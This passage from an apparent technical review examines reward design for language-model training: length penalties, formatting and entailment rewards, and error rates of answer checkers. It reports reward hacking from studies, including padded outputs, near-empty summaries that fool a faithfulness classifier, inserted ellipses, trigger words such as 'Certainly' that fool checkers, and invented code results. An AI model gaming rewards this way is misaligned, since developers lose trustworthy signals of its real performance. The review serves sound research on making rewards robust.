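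Wen and colleagues multiplied the reward by two factors. The first, $\min(25/L, 1)^{0.05}$, lowers the reward of rewrites whose length $L$ exceeds 25 tokens. The second, 0.98, applies only to rewrites that hit the length limit. Together they lower the reward of those rewrites by only about 2.9%. A small difference can still matter because the method samples 30 rewrites for each search and trains on comparisons between the best two and the worst two.

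They then trained two models on the same week of data, one with the new factors and one without, and tested both on the following week.

| Measure | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 27.56 | 22.89 |
| Share of rewrites that hit the limit | 82% | 38% |
| Relevance to clicked videos | 0.374 | 0.394 |
| Main reward | 1.334 | 1.352 |

The rise in the main reward is weak evidence of better rewrites because that reward includes the penalty. The difference in length alone could raise it by about 1.3%, which is nearly all of the observed rise. The higher relevance to clicked videos is more informative because it does not include the penalty. It suggests that training led to padding even though padding was not the best way to earn the original reward. However, this is a single pair of runs, and more than a third of the rewrites still hit the limit.

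The platform now retrains the rewriter every week. It deploys the new version only if three reward-based metrics improve and four others, including length and the share of rewrites that hit the limit, stay within set bounds. This check rejected four of the 20 versions trained over five months, three of them because metrics outside the reward were out of bounds.

### Formatting every line

Rewards for formatting can have a similar weakness. Rangapur, Jimeno Yepes and colleagues (2026), in *OCRia-1 Technical Report*, trained a model to convert images of document pages into text while preserving tables, charts and formatting. Their formatting tests check only whether formatting on the page, such as bold and italics, also appears in the output, so they measure recall alone. On a page with five bold phrases, an output entirely in bold would pass the tests for all five. Rangapur and colleagues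 worked this out from the design of the tests and added a penalty for outputs with more formatting than the page contains.

In one training run, this penalty caused the opposite failure. The policy removed formatting to avoid the penalty, and both the formatting score and the overall score collapsed. The researchers had normalised each reward term by its own spread within the group of outputs, which gave the penalties as much influence as the terms they were meant to protect. The final model did not use this normalisation.

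Their reward also discourages outputs that are too long or too short, but by different means. Most of the content terms lose credit when the output is more than about 1.5 times as long as the reference, and earn none beyond about four times. When an output is too short, the credit shrinks to as little as 30%. Long outputs also receive a separate deduction, but short ones do not. Rangapur and colleagues warn that a deduction for short outputs could make an empty page score higher than half a page.

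### Length limits on both sides

Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, do deduct reward for short outputs. Their model reads the internal activations of another language model and lists the instructions that the other model was following, including any that an attacker has hidden in a document. A judging model compares the list with the true instructions. If the list has $n$ entries and there are $K$ true instructions, the reward is

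$$r = \text{coverage} - 0.4 \times \text{unsupported share} - 0.15\,[n - 1.5K]_+ - 0.15\,[0.5K - n]_+$$

where $[x]_+$ is $x$ if positive and 0 otherwise. The unsupported share is the share of listed entries that the judge finds no support for. Lists between half and one and a half times the true length incur no length penalty, which leaves room to merge or split instructions.

Gressel and colleagues weight coverage more heavily because someone checking the list can see an invented instruction but can't notice a missing one. This weighting encourages more guessing. For a list of four entries with three of the four instructions right, another entry raises the expected score if its chance of being right is above 18%, compared with 37.5% under F1. Without the length terms, the twelve-item list from the first example would score 0.73 and the four-item list 0.65, so the reward would favor padding.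 The length penalty lowers the twelve-item list's score to −0.17.

Some padding still raises the reward within the permitted range. If the four-item list gains two paraphrases of instructions it already contains, the judge marks both as supported. The unsupported share then falls from one in four to one in six, and the reward rises from 0.65 to 0.68. Safe, generic entries have a similar effect. An instruction such as "be polite" may not appear in the prompt, but the judge does not count it as invented if the context supports it.

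The lower limit only partly discourages the model from packing everything into one long entry to avoid the penalty for unsupported entries, since a single entry that covers all four instructions still scores 0.85. With six or more instructions to find, the limit also gives a model that has recovered none of them an incentive to make some up. An empty list loses $0.075K$, while a list of the right length with nothing true in it loses 0.4.

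In testing, PRISM's average reward was 0.754, versus 0.532 for the best competing method. The comparison is between whole systems, so it does not isolate the effect of the length penalty.

### Counts that ignore correctness

Another repair is to stop giving credit once the output has enough items. Adjali, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *EAGER*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to extract events from text. For "Police arrested a man in Paris", the model should identify an arrest, the word that signals it, and its *arguments*, such as the place and the people involved. One term of the reward is

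$$R_{\text{cov}} = \frac{1}{2}\left[\min\left(1, \frac{n_e}{m_e}\right) + \min\left(1, \frac{n_a}{m_a}\right)\right]$$

where $n_e$ and $n_a$ are the numbers of events and arguments in the output, and $m_e$ and $m_a$ are the numbers in the reference. An event counts if its type is in the *schema*, the list of permitted event types.

Adjali and colleagues call this term recall, but the formula doesn't check whether an event is correct. If a text reports four arrests and the model lists four weddings, the event half of the term is still 1, provided weddings are in the schema. Items beyond the reference number add nothing to this term, and a separate over-generation term, which also compares only numbers, deducts reward for them. Together the two terms encourage the right number of events, and only a separate F1 term distinguishes arrests from weddings.

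The F1 term may contribute nothing on difficult texts, where it would be most useful. The method normalises each term within the group of outputs and then adds the results. If every output has an F1 of zero, the term doesn't affect their ranking, and an output with the right number of events can gain probability even though all the events are wrong.

In tests on seven datasets, over-generation was the most common type of error when the only rewards were F1 and a format check, which suggests that F1 alone did not prevent padding. That version averaged an F1 of 27.4 on a 100-point scale. At that score, adding a guess raises the expected F1 if its chance of being right is above roughly 14%. Adding the clamped count raised the average to 28.5, adding the over-generation term instead raised it to 28.8, and using all six terms raised it to 30.8.

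The averages hide large differences between datasets. The table below gives the average F1 for each dataset, ordered by the average number of events per text, which is calculated from the dataset sizes in the paper.

| Dataset | Events per text | F1 and format only | + over-generation term | + clamped count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M2E2 (news) | 0.2 | 30.2 | 39.2 | 31.5 |
| PHEE (drug safety) | 1.0 | 53.7 | 58.3 | 58.0 |
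| WikiEvents (news) | 1.1 | 20.1 | 23.0 | 21.4 |
| CASIE (cybersecurity) | 6.2 | 15.7 | 13.0 | 16.1 |
| GENIA 2013 (biomedicine) | 9.0 | 24.1 | 22.1 | 24.2 |
| GENIA 2011 (biomedicine) | 14.1 | 26.1 | 26.5 | 26.3 |
| MLEE (biomedicine) | 23.0 | 21.6 | 19.3 | 21.5 |

The over-generation term raised the score on all three datasets with about one event per text or fewer, but lowered it on three of the four with more. This is probably because the term deducts reward for listing too many events but not for listing too few, so a model that is unsure of the number earns more reward by listing fewer. That would hurt the score more in texts with many events, where there is more to leave out.

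The error counts show a similar trade-off. Compared with training on F1 and format alone, every other version of the reward led to at least 2,086 fewer surplus arguments, but also to between 430 and 2,422 more missing ones. The surplus fell even when only the clamped count was added, which is surprising because that term doesn't penalise a surplus. The version with all six terms missed 956 more arguments than the baseline.

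## What does a model learn when unsupported statements are penalised?

Limits on length or on the number of items apply equally to true and invented items. A more direct way to discourage invention is to compare each statement with a source text and lower the reward when the source does not support it. This is called an *entailment reward* or, in recent work on long answers, a *grounding reward*. The source may be an article to summarise, a document that comes with the question, or pages from a web search.

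### Combining the checks into one score

A program first splits the output into sentences or into *claims*, which are short statements of a single fact. An entailment classifier or a judging model then scores each one against the source, with a probability or with a plain yes or no. (The deduplication term in the text-game experiments used such a classifier to find repeated facts instead.) The last step combines the scores, usually by one of these rules:

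- The *mean* is the average score. With yes-or-no scores it equals precision, the share of claims that the source supports.
- The *minimum* is the score of the weakest claim.
- An *all-or-nothing* rule gives 1 if every claim passes and 0 otherwise. With yes-or-no scores it is the same as the minimum.

The choice affects how much the model says. Suppose the source supports each claim with an independent probability of 0.95.

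| Claims in the answer | Expected supported claims | Expected mean | Chance that all pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.85 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| 10 | 9.5 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 30 | 28.5 | 0.95 | 0.21 |

An all-or-nothing reward is higher on average for the answer with three claims, although the one with ten contains over three times as many supported claims. The mean is the same for both, but only because the claims are equally reliable. Suppose a model could make four claims, with probabilities of being supported of 0.99, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60. The expected mean is 0.86 if it makes all four, 0.95 if it drops the last, and 0.99 if it keeps only the first. The same cuts raise the expected all-or-nothing reward more, from 0.51 to 0.85 to 0.99.

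Adding safe but trivial claims dilutes a false one and so raises the mean score, as with the stale-belief penalty in *Agent-BRACE*. This does not help under the all-or-nothing rule, which gives 0 as long as the false claim remains. However, that rule also gives 0 whether an answer has one error or twenty. If every output in a group contains an error, all the outputs get the same reward and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

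### Early entailment rewards for summaries

Pasunuru and Bansal (2018), in *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment*, trained a model to summarise news articles. Their classifier estimated the probability that each generated sentence follows from a human-written reference summary, and the reward averaged these probabilities. Using the whole article as the source worked less well, probably because the classifier had learned from short texts. To stop very short sentences from getting misleadingly high scores, they multiplied the average by a length ratio:

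$$R = \text{mean entailment} \times \frac{\text{tokens in the summary}}{\text{tokens in the reference}}$$

The published formula has no upper limit, so a summary with a mean entailment score of 0.4 that is twice as long as the reference earns more than one with a mean of 0.7 that is the same length as the reference. Pasunuru and Bansal also kept some supervised training, which would have restrained such padding. The entailment reward raised the average entailment score from 27.2% to 29.0%, as measured by the same classifier. Human raters judging relevance preferred their best model in 55 cases out of 100 and an earlier system in 34, but the best model was also rewarded for including important words.

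A year later, Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, tested how well such classifiers judge summaries. They hand-labelled 503 sentences from summarisation models. A classifier trained on a standard collection of entailment pairs reached 51.5% accuracy, and one trained on fact-checking data reached 52.1%, with both classes weighted equally so that guessing would give 50%. The training pairs were mostly single short sentences, whereas a summary sentence can draw on several parts of an article. Summarisation models also make characteristic mistakes, mainly wrong names, numbers and pronouns.

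Kryściński and colleagues built about a million training examples by paraphrasing sentences from news articles, negating them, or swapping their names, numbers and pronouns. A classifier trained on these examples reached 74% accuracy, which is much better than chance, but it still makes many errors that a policy could exploit.

Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*, trained a summariser using rewards from a classifier that was 79% accurate at judging whether a summary was faithful to an article. After training, more than 90% of the summaries were at most two tokens long. The shortest summary in the classifier's training data had seven tokens, so the classifier had not been trained to reject nearly empty ones. Such summaries may even be technically faithful, since they contain almost nothing that could be wrong.

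### Keeping the model close to its starting point

Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, avoided that collapse in their larger models. They used XSum, a dataset of about 200,000 BBC articles whose opening sentences serve as reference summaries. Those sentences often contain details missing from the rest of the article, so a model that imitates them learns to add unsupported details.

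They first trained a summariser on the references and then applied an entailment reward that compares the summary directly with the article. For each token $y_n$ of the summary, the reward is

$$r_n = (1-\alpha)\, e_n + \alpha \log \frac{\pi_0(y_n)}{\pi(y_n)}$$

At the final token, $e_n$ is the logarithm of the classifier's probability that the article entails the whole summary, and it is zero at every other token. The second part is the *anchor*, a penalty on the current policy $\pi$ for drifting from the original summariser $\pi_0$, similar to the one Ramamurthy and colleagues used.

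The table shows results for an 11-billion-parameter model with a strong anchor ($\alpha = 0.2$) and a weak one ($\alpha = 0.1$). Sampling was also less random in the strong version, so the anchor is not the only difference. The last three columns come from 100 summaries, each rated by three people.

| Model | Classifier accepts | Length in tokens | Tokens also in article | Raters: supported | Raters: salient | Raters: concise |
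|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the entailment reward | 64% | 21.7 | 69% | 27% | 62% | 35% |
| Strong anchor | 83% | 20.1 | 72% | 39% | 71% | 45% |
| Weak anchor | 95% | 17.7 | 75% | 57% | 78% | 61% |

With the weak anchor, the classifier's acceptance rate rose by 31 points and the raters' by 29, so this was not reward hacking. The summaries became 18% shorter, but raters found them better at conveying the important information. The model also didn't resort to copying long passages, as a measure of the average length of copied spans rose only from 0.79 to 0.98.

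The classifier was still far too lenient. If the rated sample is typical, raters would reject at least four in ten of the summaries it accepted from the weakly anchored model. The raters had to answer "no" if a summary deviated even slightly from the article. Roit and colleagues point out that training cannot remove errors that the classifier does not detect.

Roit and colleagues also examined 60 summaries whose classification changed during training, nearly always from unsupported to supported. In 27 of them the model had dropped a detail, such as the suspected crime in a report of two arrests. In 13 it had chosen a vaguer description, such as saying that astronauts had "returned to Earth" rather than "landed in Florida". Both changes make a summary less likely to contain unsupported statements, but also less informative. In a model with 220 million parameters, trained with the strong-anchor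 settings, this tendency was so strong that the summaries shrank to half the length of the references. The larger models' summaries barely changed in length under those settings. Roit and colleagues suggest that larger policies can better satisfy both parts of the reward, and that a larger original summariser gives lower probabilities to uninformative summaries.

### Shortcuts that a classifier can take

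A classifier can score well on test data by relying on features that merely correlate with the right answer. Brevity is the clearest example of training exploiting such a weakness, as the two-token summaries show.

Other cues can be much more arbitrary. Pang and colleagues trained a scorer to predict which words in a translation contained no error. In its training data, experts had marked 98.3% of ellipses as error-free. When they used the scorer as the reward for a translation model, the share of translations containing an ellipsis grew to more than three quarters. Translation quality on a standard word-overlap measure fell from 23.1 to at most 21.0. In another run, the model inserted the word "conduct" where it made no sense.

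A reward classifier's high accuracy on test data does little to stop a model from learning to exploit its errors. In a synthetic experiment by Pang and colleagues, a classifier recognised valid Sudoku grids with 99.3% accuracy. Only 0.05% of its training examples were wrongly labelled as valid, but all of those ended in the digit 7, and no other example did. After a model was trained with this classifier as its reward, about 85% of the grids it generated ended in 7 and fewer than 15% were valid.

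Word overlap is a likely shortcut for an entailment classifier. A classifier that relied on it would wrongly accept that "The judge accused the minister" follows from "The minister accused the judge", because the two sentences use the same words. In Roit and colleagues' experiment, the share of summary tokens that also occur in the article rose from 69% to 75%. This could be because the policy learned to exploit overlap or because it stopped inventing names and places. The human ratings support the second explanation.

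Negation can mislead a checker too. Kryściński and colleagues describe an earlier method that extracted facts as a subject, a relation and an object, and could not handle negated relations or synonyms. The evidence for this weakness comes from testing the checker, not from training a model against it. Kryściński and colleagues also found that negation errors were less common in summaries than wrong names or numbers, so a policy would have fewer chances to come across this weakness.

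### Precision, detail and relevance in long answers

Long answers give a model far more room to choose what to say. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on open questions. One language model splits each answer into claims and checks them against search results. If $F$ of the $T$ claims have support, the reward is

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu W$$

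The first term is a smoothed precision. The second rewards detail, with diminishing returns. $W$ is 1 if a judging model prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

The extra 1 in the denominator prevents division by zero, but it also favours longer answers. An answer with one claim, if supported, scores 0.50, and an answer with ten supported claims scores 0.91. If each claim has a 0.95 chance of being supported, the expected score is 0.71 for three claims and 0.86 for ten, whereas an all-or-nothing rule would give the three-claim answer the higher expected score.

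The researchers varied the weights and measured precision, the number of supported claims, and how often a stronger judging model preferred the answers over the original model's. They averaged the results over six sets of questions.

| Detail weight $\lambda$ | Relevance weight $\mu$ | Precision | Supported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
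| 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

Training on precision alone cut the average number of unsupported claims from 22.1 to 10.1, and the answers made fewer claims in total but more supported ones. It also made the answers less relevant. Adding the detail term reduced relevance further but improved both factual measures. For example, when asked who Leon Wildes is in an early experiment, the model made only supported claims, but few were about him. It said he is an immigration attorney, offered to explain immigration law instead, and listed many correct facts about it.

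The relevance term largely solved this problem. The paper's main model sets the detail weight to zero, so the logarithmic count does not affect the headline results. Even a small weight can still have a large effect. If an answer has 30 supported claims out of 40, precision alone makes another claim worthwhile when its chance of support exceeds 73%. A detail weight of 0.1 lowers that threshold only to 65%. With the relevance term in place, however, this weight raised the number of supported claims from 29.0 to 44.2. The study had no human ratings, so all of these measures depend on language models.

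### An all-or-nothing reward that kept the correct claims

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) argues for an all-or-nothing reward. A judging model reads the whole answer alongside documents from the web and gives 1 if it finds no contradiction and 0 otherwise. In biographies written by an 8-billion-parameter model, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6, so nearly all the claims the model stopped making were wrong.

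The reward alone can discourage correct answers. For short questions, "I don't know" earns a reward of 1, so a model that is 90% sure of an answer does better to abstain. A penalty for drifting from the original model preserved the correct answers. In one comparison, a weak drift penalty led to brief, uninformative outputs, and tripling it restored their quality. With a suitable drift penalty, the model abstained on 55% of a set of factual questions, and its accuracy on those it attempted rose from 22% to 40%.

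The paper attributes its method's success largely to the binary score. A model trained instead on the share of supported claims fell from 54.7 to 42.2 on a test of general helpfulness, while the binary version scored 53.9. But that reward appears to have lacked a relevance term, and Chen, Kulikov and colleagues found a similar loss of quality when they left that term out. A closer comparison used the same judging model but asked it for a rating from 0 to 10. The policy learned to exploit the judging model's bias towards certain styles, which does support the case for a binary score.

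### Rewarding what the answer should contain

A penalty for unsupported statements does not discourage a model from leaving out something important. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, therefore gave each question a *rubric*, a checklist of points that a good answer should cover. Two language models wrote candidate rubrics, and a third merged them into a list of at most 25 points, some required and some optional. An answer scores up to 0.8 for covering the required points and, if it covers all of them, up to 0.2 more for optional ones. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also rewards coverage of a checklist, but builds it from verified claims in the original model's answers, so it rewards facts that the model could already state.

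Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on 4,000 questions, half of them with a document, changing only the reward between runs. In the table, $G$ is 1 if no sentence is unsupported or contradictory and 0 otherwise, $C$ is rubric coverage, $F$ is the number of supported sentences, and $W$ is 1 if a judging model picks the answer over the original model's. The second reward adapts the formula of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, replacing precision with the stricter $G$.

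| Reward | Fully supported answers | Rubric coverage | Factual sentences | New checklist tasks | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 21% | 0.46 | 16.0 | 12.6% | 20.8% |
| $G$ | 41% | 0.33 | 11.7 | 9.0% | 10.8% |
| $G + 0.1\log(1+F) + 0.1W$ | 31% | 0.42 | 19.9 | 13.1% | 20.6% |
| $0.5G + 0.5C$ | 26% | 0.48 | 23.0 | 13.5% | 18.0% |
| $0.5G + 0.4C + 0.1W$ | 27% | 0.50 | 24.9 | 13.6% | 29.2% |
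| $C$ | 10% | 0.55 | 36.0 | 15.9% | 37.6% |

The first three measures are averages over four sets of factual questions. The last two columns measure transfer to other kinds of task. They show the share of tasks solved on a benchmark scored by checklists and the share of creative-writing comparisons won against a fixed model.

Rewarding $G$ alone nearly doubled the share of fully supported answers but reduced coverage and roughly halved the success rate in creative writing. Rewarding coverage alone had the opposite effects. Only the model rewarded on all three terms beat the original model on support and on both transfer tests, although it gained only one point on the checklist tasks. Those tasks also resemble the rubric reward, so creative writing is the more independent test of transfer.

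The average loss of coverage under $G$ overstates the effect of the grounding reward. About 70% of the loss comes from biographies that the model had to write from memory, where coverage fell from 0.39 to below 0.05 in every trained version, even the one rewarded only for coverage. The effect is clearer on questions with a document, where rewarding $G$ alone raised the share of fully supported answers from 44% to 81% but reduced coverage from 0.60 to 0.43 and the number of factual sentences from 9.5 to 4.6. With the three-term reward, 58% of answers to these questions were fully supported, coverage was 0.75, and the number of sentences was about 15.

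Much of the gain under $G$ may be due to length alone. The original model's answers average 9.5 sentences, and 44% are fully supported. If each sentence has the same independent chance of support, that chance is about 92%. Cutting the answers to 4.6 sentences would then raise the fully supported share to 67% without changing that chance. By the same rough calculation, the model rewarded only for coverage supports about 95% of its sentences, more than the original, but only 25% of its answers are fully supported because it writes 28 factual sentences per answer. An all-or-nothing measure therefore penalises length in both training and evaluation.

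The incentives explain why a logarithmic count compensates only partly. For a model whose sentences each have a 95% chance of support, going from 10 sentences to 20 lowers the expected value of $G$ by 0.24 and raises the detail term by about 0.06. A rubric rewards the right sentence more. With ten required points, covering another one adds 0.032 to the three-term reward. If the answer so far has a 60% chance of passing, adding that sentence is worthwhile when its chance of support is above 89%. If the chance of passing is only 20%, the threshold drops to 68%, so the grounding term discourages guesses least in answers that are probably wrong already.

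Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. In early runs with $G$ alone, the answers became much shorter within a few steps, and the researchers added a fixed penalty for very short ones. The paper's tables are inconsistent about which results belong to which of the first two rewards, but both rewards raised full support from 21% to about 50%, cut coverage from 0.36 to 0.22 or less, and cut success on the checklist tasks by more than half. The three-term reward again improved on the original model on every measure.

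### Support by a source and truth

All of these rewards measure agreement with a text, so if an article gives the wrong death toll, a model gets a higher entailment reward for repeating the error than for correcting it.

A true statement can also lack support. One of Roit and colleagues' summaries called Kevin O'Malley the Irish ambassador, which he had been, but the article never mentioned his job. This is an error in a summary of that article, though it would be useful in a general answer about O'Malley. Additions of this kind, mostly names, numbers, places and roles, made up 28 of the 39 failures the researchers examined from their best model. The classifier had accepted most of them, and the researchers suspect it relied on what it had learned in training instead of on the article.

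Chen, Asai and colleagues use a reward that penalises only contradictions. This avoids penalising true statements that the search missed, but an answer with an obscure invented detail still gets a reward of 1 if none of the retrieved documents mentions that detail.

Wang and colleagues use "grounding" to mean support from a document when there is one, and from reliable world knowledge otherwise. For their 2,000 training questions without a document, the judging model may rely on its own knowledge. The reward then depends on the judging model's beliefs, and it does not penalise the policy for a false belief that both models share.

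## What happens when the extractor misreads the output?

A grounding reward can fail because the source or the judging model is wrong. Any reward can also fail earlier, when the extractor misreads the output. Most measurements of this problem come from maths, where an output usually has one final answer and researchers have other ways to check it.

### Reading a final answer

The prompt usually asks the model to box its answer with a command from LaTeX, a typesetting language for mathematics. The checker then takes three steps.

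1. *Locating.* The program searches the output for the box and copies its contents.
2. *Normalising.* It removes differences that do not matter, such as spaces and dollar signs.
3. *Comparing.* It tests the result against a reference answer. One design compares the two as strings, then as numbers within a small tolerance, and finally as algebraic expressions.

Each step can go wrong:

- *Equivalent fractions.* A checker that compares strings rejects 12/36 when the reference is 1/3.
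- *Units.* If the reference is "5", a strict checker rejects "5 cm". A checker that strips units accepts it, but also accepts "5 km".
- *A missing box.* An output that ends "so the answer is 5" may be right, but a program that reads only boxes finds nothing.
- *Several answers.* If the model boxes 12, notices a mistake and boxes 15, a program that reads the first box scores the abandoned answer. A program that accepts a match in any box avoids this, but gives the model a reason to box several guesses, as a coverage reward would.

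In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) tested four checker configurations by rewriting 4,990 reference answers in ways that cannot change their meaning, such as adding a full stop. Any rejection is therefore a false negative, and nobody has to judge the cases by hand. The four configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites they were supposed to handle. Two of them used the same library, Math-Verify, with different settings, and gave different results on 49.9% of the cases. With the library's default settings, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures.

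Xin also tried answers that were off by one. Three configurations rejected them all. The fourth allows a relative error of one part in 10,000, so it rejected them all when the reference was below 10,000 and accepted them all when it was 10,000 or more. These tests measure how checkers treat each kind of rewrite, but models produce some rewrites more often than others, so the rates in training can be quite different.

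### How often checkers are wrong

The table shows rates that Gupta and Joshi collected from studies of real checkers. MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition problems.

| Checker | Material | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% |
| Rules | Several maths datasets | not given | 7–14% |
| Rules | General science questions | not given | 42–65% |
| Language model | MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% |
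| Reward model (AceMath-7B-RM) | Right answers and corrupted ones | 2.0% | 39.2% |

When rules make mistakes, they mostly reject right answers, and their false negative rate is much higher for science questions than for maths. The language model accepted a third of the wrong answers, but learned checkers do not always err in that direction, as the reward model in the last row shows.

*TinyV* (2025) reports that 38.5% of about 226,000 outputs that rule-based checking rejected were right. This widely quoted figure is a share of the rejected outputs, so it shouldn't be read as the false negative rate, which is the share of right outputs that are rejected. Suppose 80 of 100 outputs are right and the false negative rate is 15%. If the checker rejects all 20 wrong outputs, it also rejects 12 right ones, so 37.5% of its rejections are mistakes.

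An average error rate can also hide differences between languages. In *Multilingual Verifier Bias in RLVR* (2026), an exact-match checker scored three models on maths problems in several languages. It never accepted a wrong answer, but the share of correct answers it rejected varied strongly with the language. That share was highest in English for two of the models and in Japanese for the third, because each model had its own formatting habit that the checker could not read. A researcher who looked only at the rewards might conclude that the third model was bad at maths in Japanese.

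### What random errors do to the reward

Let $a$ be the false positive rate and $b$ the false negative rate. Suppose the errors are random, meaning that the chance of an error depends only on whether the output is right. A right output then gets a reward of 1 with probability $1-b$, and a wrong output gets one with probability $a$. If $r^*$ is the intended reward, which is 1 or 0, and $\tilde{r}$ is the proxy reward, a single formula covers both cases:

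$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde{r} \mid r^*] = a + (1-a-b)\,r^*$$

Suppose the extractor marks 5% of wrong outputs as right ($a = 0.05$) and 20% of right outputs as wrong ($b = 0.20$). Right outputs then average a reward of 0.80 and wrong ones 0.05. The difference is 0.75, compared with 1 if the extractor made no mistakes, so the signal is a quarter weaker. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which removes the constant $a$.

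Dividing by the standard deviation complicates this a little. In a large group where a share $p$ of the outputs is right, the checker rewards a share $q = a + (1-a-b)p$. The average advantages of right and wrong outputs then differ by

$$D = \frac{1-a-b}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}$$

If 20% of the outputs are right, these error rates lower $D$ from 2.5 to 1.9, a loss of 25%. If 90% are right, they lower it from 3.3 to 1.7, a loss of about half. The loss is larger in the second case because the checker has more right outputs to reject.

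The theory in *Rate or Fate?* (2026) predicts that the policy still improves when $1-a-b$ is positive, only more slowly. It drifts without direction when this number is zero and gets worse when it is negative. By this account, a checker could flip 40% of all verdicts and the policy would still improve, although only a fifth of the signal would remain.

Slower learning may still produce a worse final model, because training runs have a fixed budget and many include a penalty for drifting from the original model. Errors weaken the reward but not the penalty, so the trained model stays closer to the original. Gupta and Joshi give this as one reason why some studies find lasting losses from random errors, while theory that leaves out the penalty predicts only a delay.

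Random errors do less damage in training than in choosing a single output. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) tested both uses with a 1-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. When 10% of the checker's verdicts were flipped, two training runs reached 0.91 and 1.06 times the result with exact verdicts, which is no measurable loss. The same error rate removed 43% of the gain from using the checker to pick the best of several answers. Training is less affected because it averages over 32 groups of eight outputs in each of 80 steps, while a single wrong verdict can decide which answer is picked.

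### Errors tied to a wording or format

The derivation fails when an error depends on how the model writes. Egashira, Vero and colleagues call such errors *systematic* in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026). These errors can become more or less frequent during training because the model can learn to trigger or avoid them.

Suppose a checker rejects correct answers written as fractions, and 20% of correct answers are fractions. The false negative rate starts at 20%, as in the random case. But correct decimals get a reward of 1 and correct fractions get 0, so training makes decimals more common and the false negative rate falls towards zero.

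A systematic false positive can spread during training, as the keyword did in the locked-door example. If the checker accepts any answer containing a certain phrase, and 5% of wrong answers contain it at the start of training, $a$ starts at 0.05. Once every output contains the phrase, $a$ is 1 and $b$ is 0, so $1-a-b$ is zero.

Egashira and colleagues tested both kinds of error on sums of three to six decimal numbers. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps, using a checker that was exact except for the errors they added. Both models answered about 20% of problems correctly before training and about 90% after training with no added errors.

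Systematic false negatives mostly delayed learning. When the checker rejected right answers that used a common LaTeX marker, the models first stopped using the marker and then learned the task. In a more extreme test, the checker rejected every answer that a language detector classified as English. Almost all right answers failed at first, but the Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, and the OLMo model learned to repeat English words in a way that the detector misclassified. Both then improved at arithmetic, so final accuracy is a poor measure of whether the output is still in a form people want.

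False positives did more harm. When the checker accepted answers that were close but not correct, the false positive rate rose to nearly 1 by about step 50 and learning stalled. The models had learned to give approximate answers, and exact answers earned no extra reward.

Final accuracy depended on which keyword the checker looked for. It accepted any output that contained "Certainly" in one experiment and "python" in another. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 85.6% with the exact checker, 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python". With "Certainly", the model put the word at the start and usually then did the arithmetic properly. With "python", it wrote code that nobody ran and then made up the code's result.

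To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues define a trigger's *conditional advantage*. They take all the outputs that contain the trigger, compute each one's advantage under the exact checker, and average the results:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y \in S_t} A^*(y)$$

Here $S_t$ is the set of outputs that contain trigger $t$, and $A^*(y)$ is the advantage of output $y$. A negative $C(t)$ means outputs with the trigger tend to be worse than other outputs. In further experiments with three-token phrases, triggers that were common at the start led to collapse if $C(t)$ was negative and to a plateau if it was positive. Rare triggers with a negative $C(t)$ tended to disappear, because the true part of the reward favored outputs without them.

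The initial error rate did not predict these outcomes. One comparison used two checkers, one that accepted close answers on both sides of the true value and one that accepted them on only one side. The one-sided checker accepted fewer wrong answers at the start but led to worse results, especially for the OLMo model. Egashira and colleagues suggest that it pushed the model to systematically overestimate or underestimate.

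### Why the studies of noise disagree

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, make the main case that training tolerates errors. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems, with a reward equal to the share of unit tests passed. In the main experiment, they picked groups of outputs at random and reversed every test result in those groups, choosing again each time a prompt came up.

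With 20% of groups reversed, the average score on 90 other problems stayed within a point of the 89.0% reached without errors, though the confidence interval includes a loss of 2.9 points. At 30% the score was 2.0 points lower, and at 40% and above it dropped substantially.

Reversing a whole group is a mild kind of error. It changes the sign of every advantage $A$ but keeps their sizes, so with a reversal probability $\epsilon$ the average is

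$$(1-\epsilon)A + \epsilon(-A) = (1-2\epsilon)A$$

At 20%, training therefore keeps 60% of the signal, and the signal's direction doesn't change. An extractor that misreads one output changes only that output's reward, which can change how the outputs in the group rank. Plesner and colleagues also tested this, and found that reversing the results of 10% of individual outputs lowered the final score from 88.4% to 86.3%, while reversing 10% of whole groups left it at 88.3%. The 86.3% figure comes from only two runs.

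Studies also disagree about whether false positives or false negatives do more damage. According to Arunkumar and colleagues, Mitsuhashi and colleagues (2026) injected both kinds of error at random into training on GSM8K and found false negatives more damaging. *Rate or Fate?* and *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026), which tests a 1.5-billion-parameter model, found false positives more damaging.

| Study | Policy and task | Errors | Result |
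|---|---|---|---|
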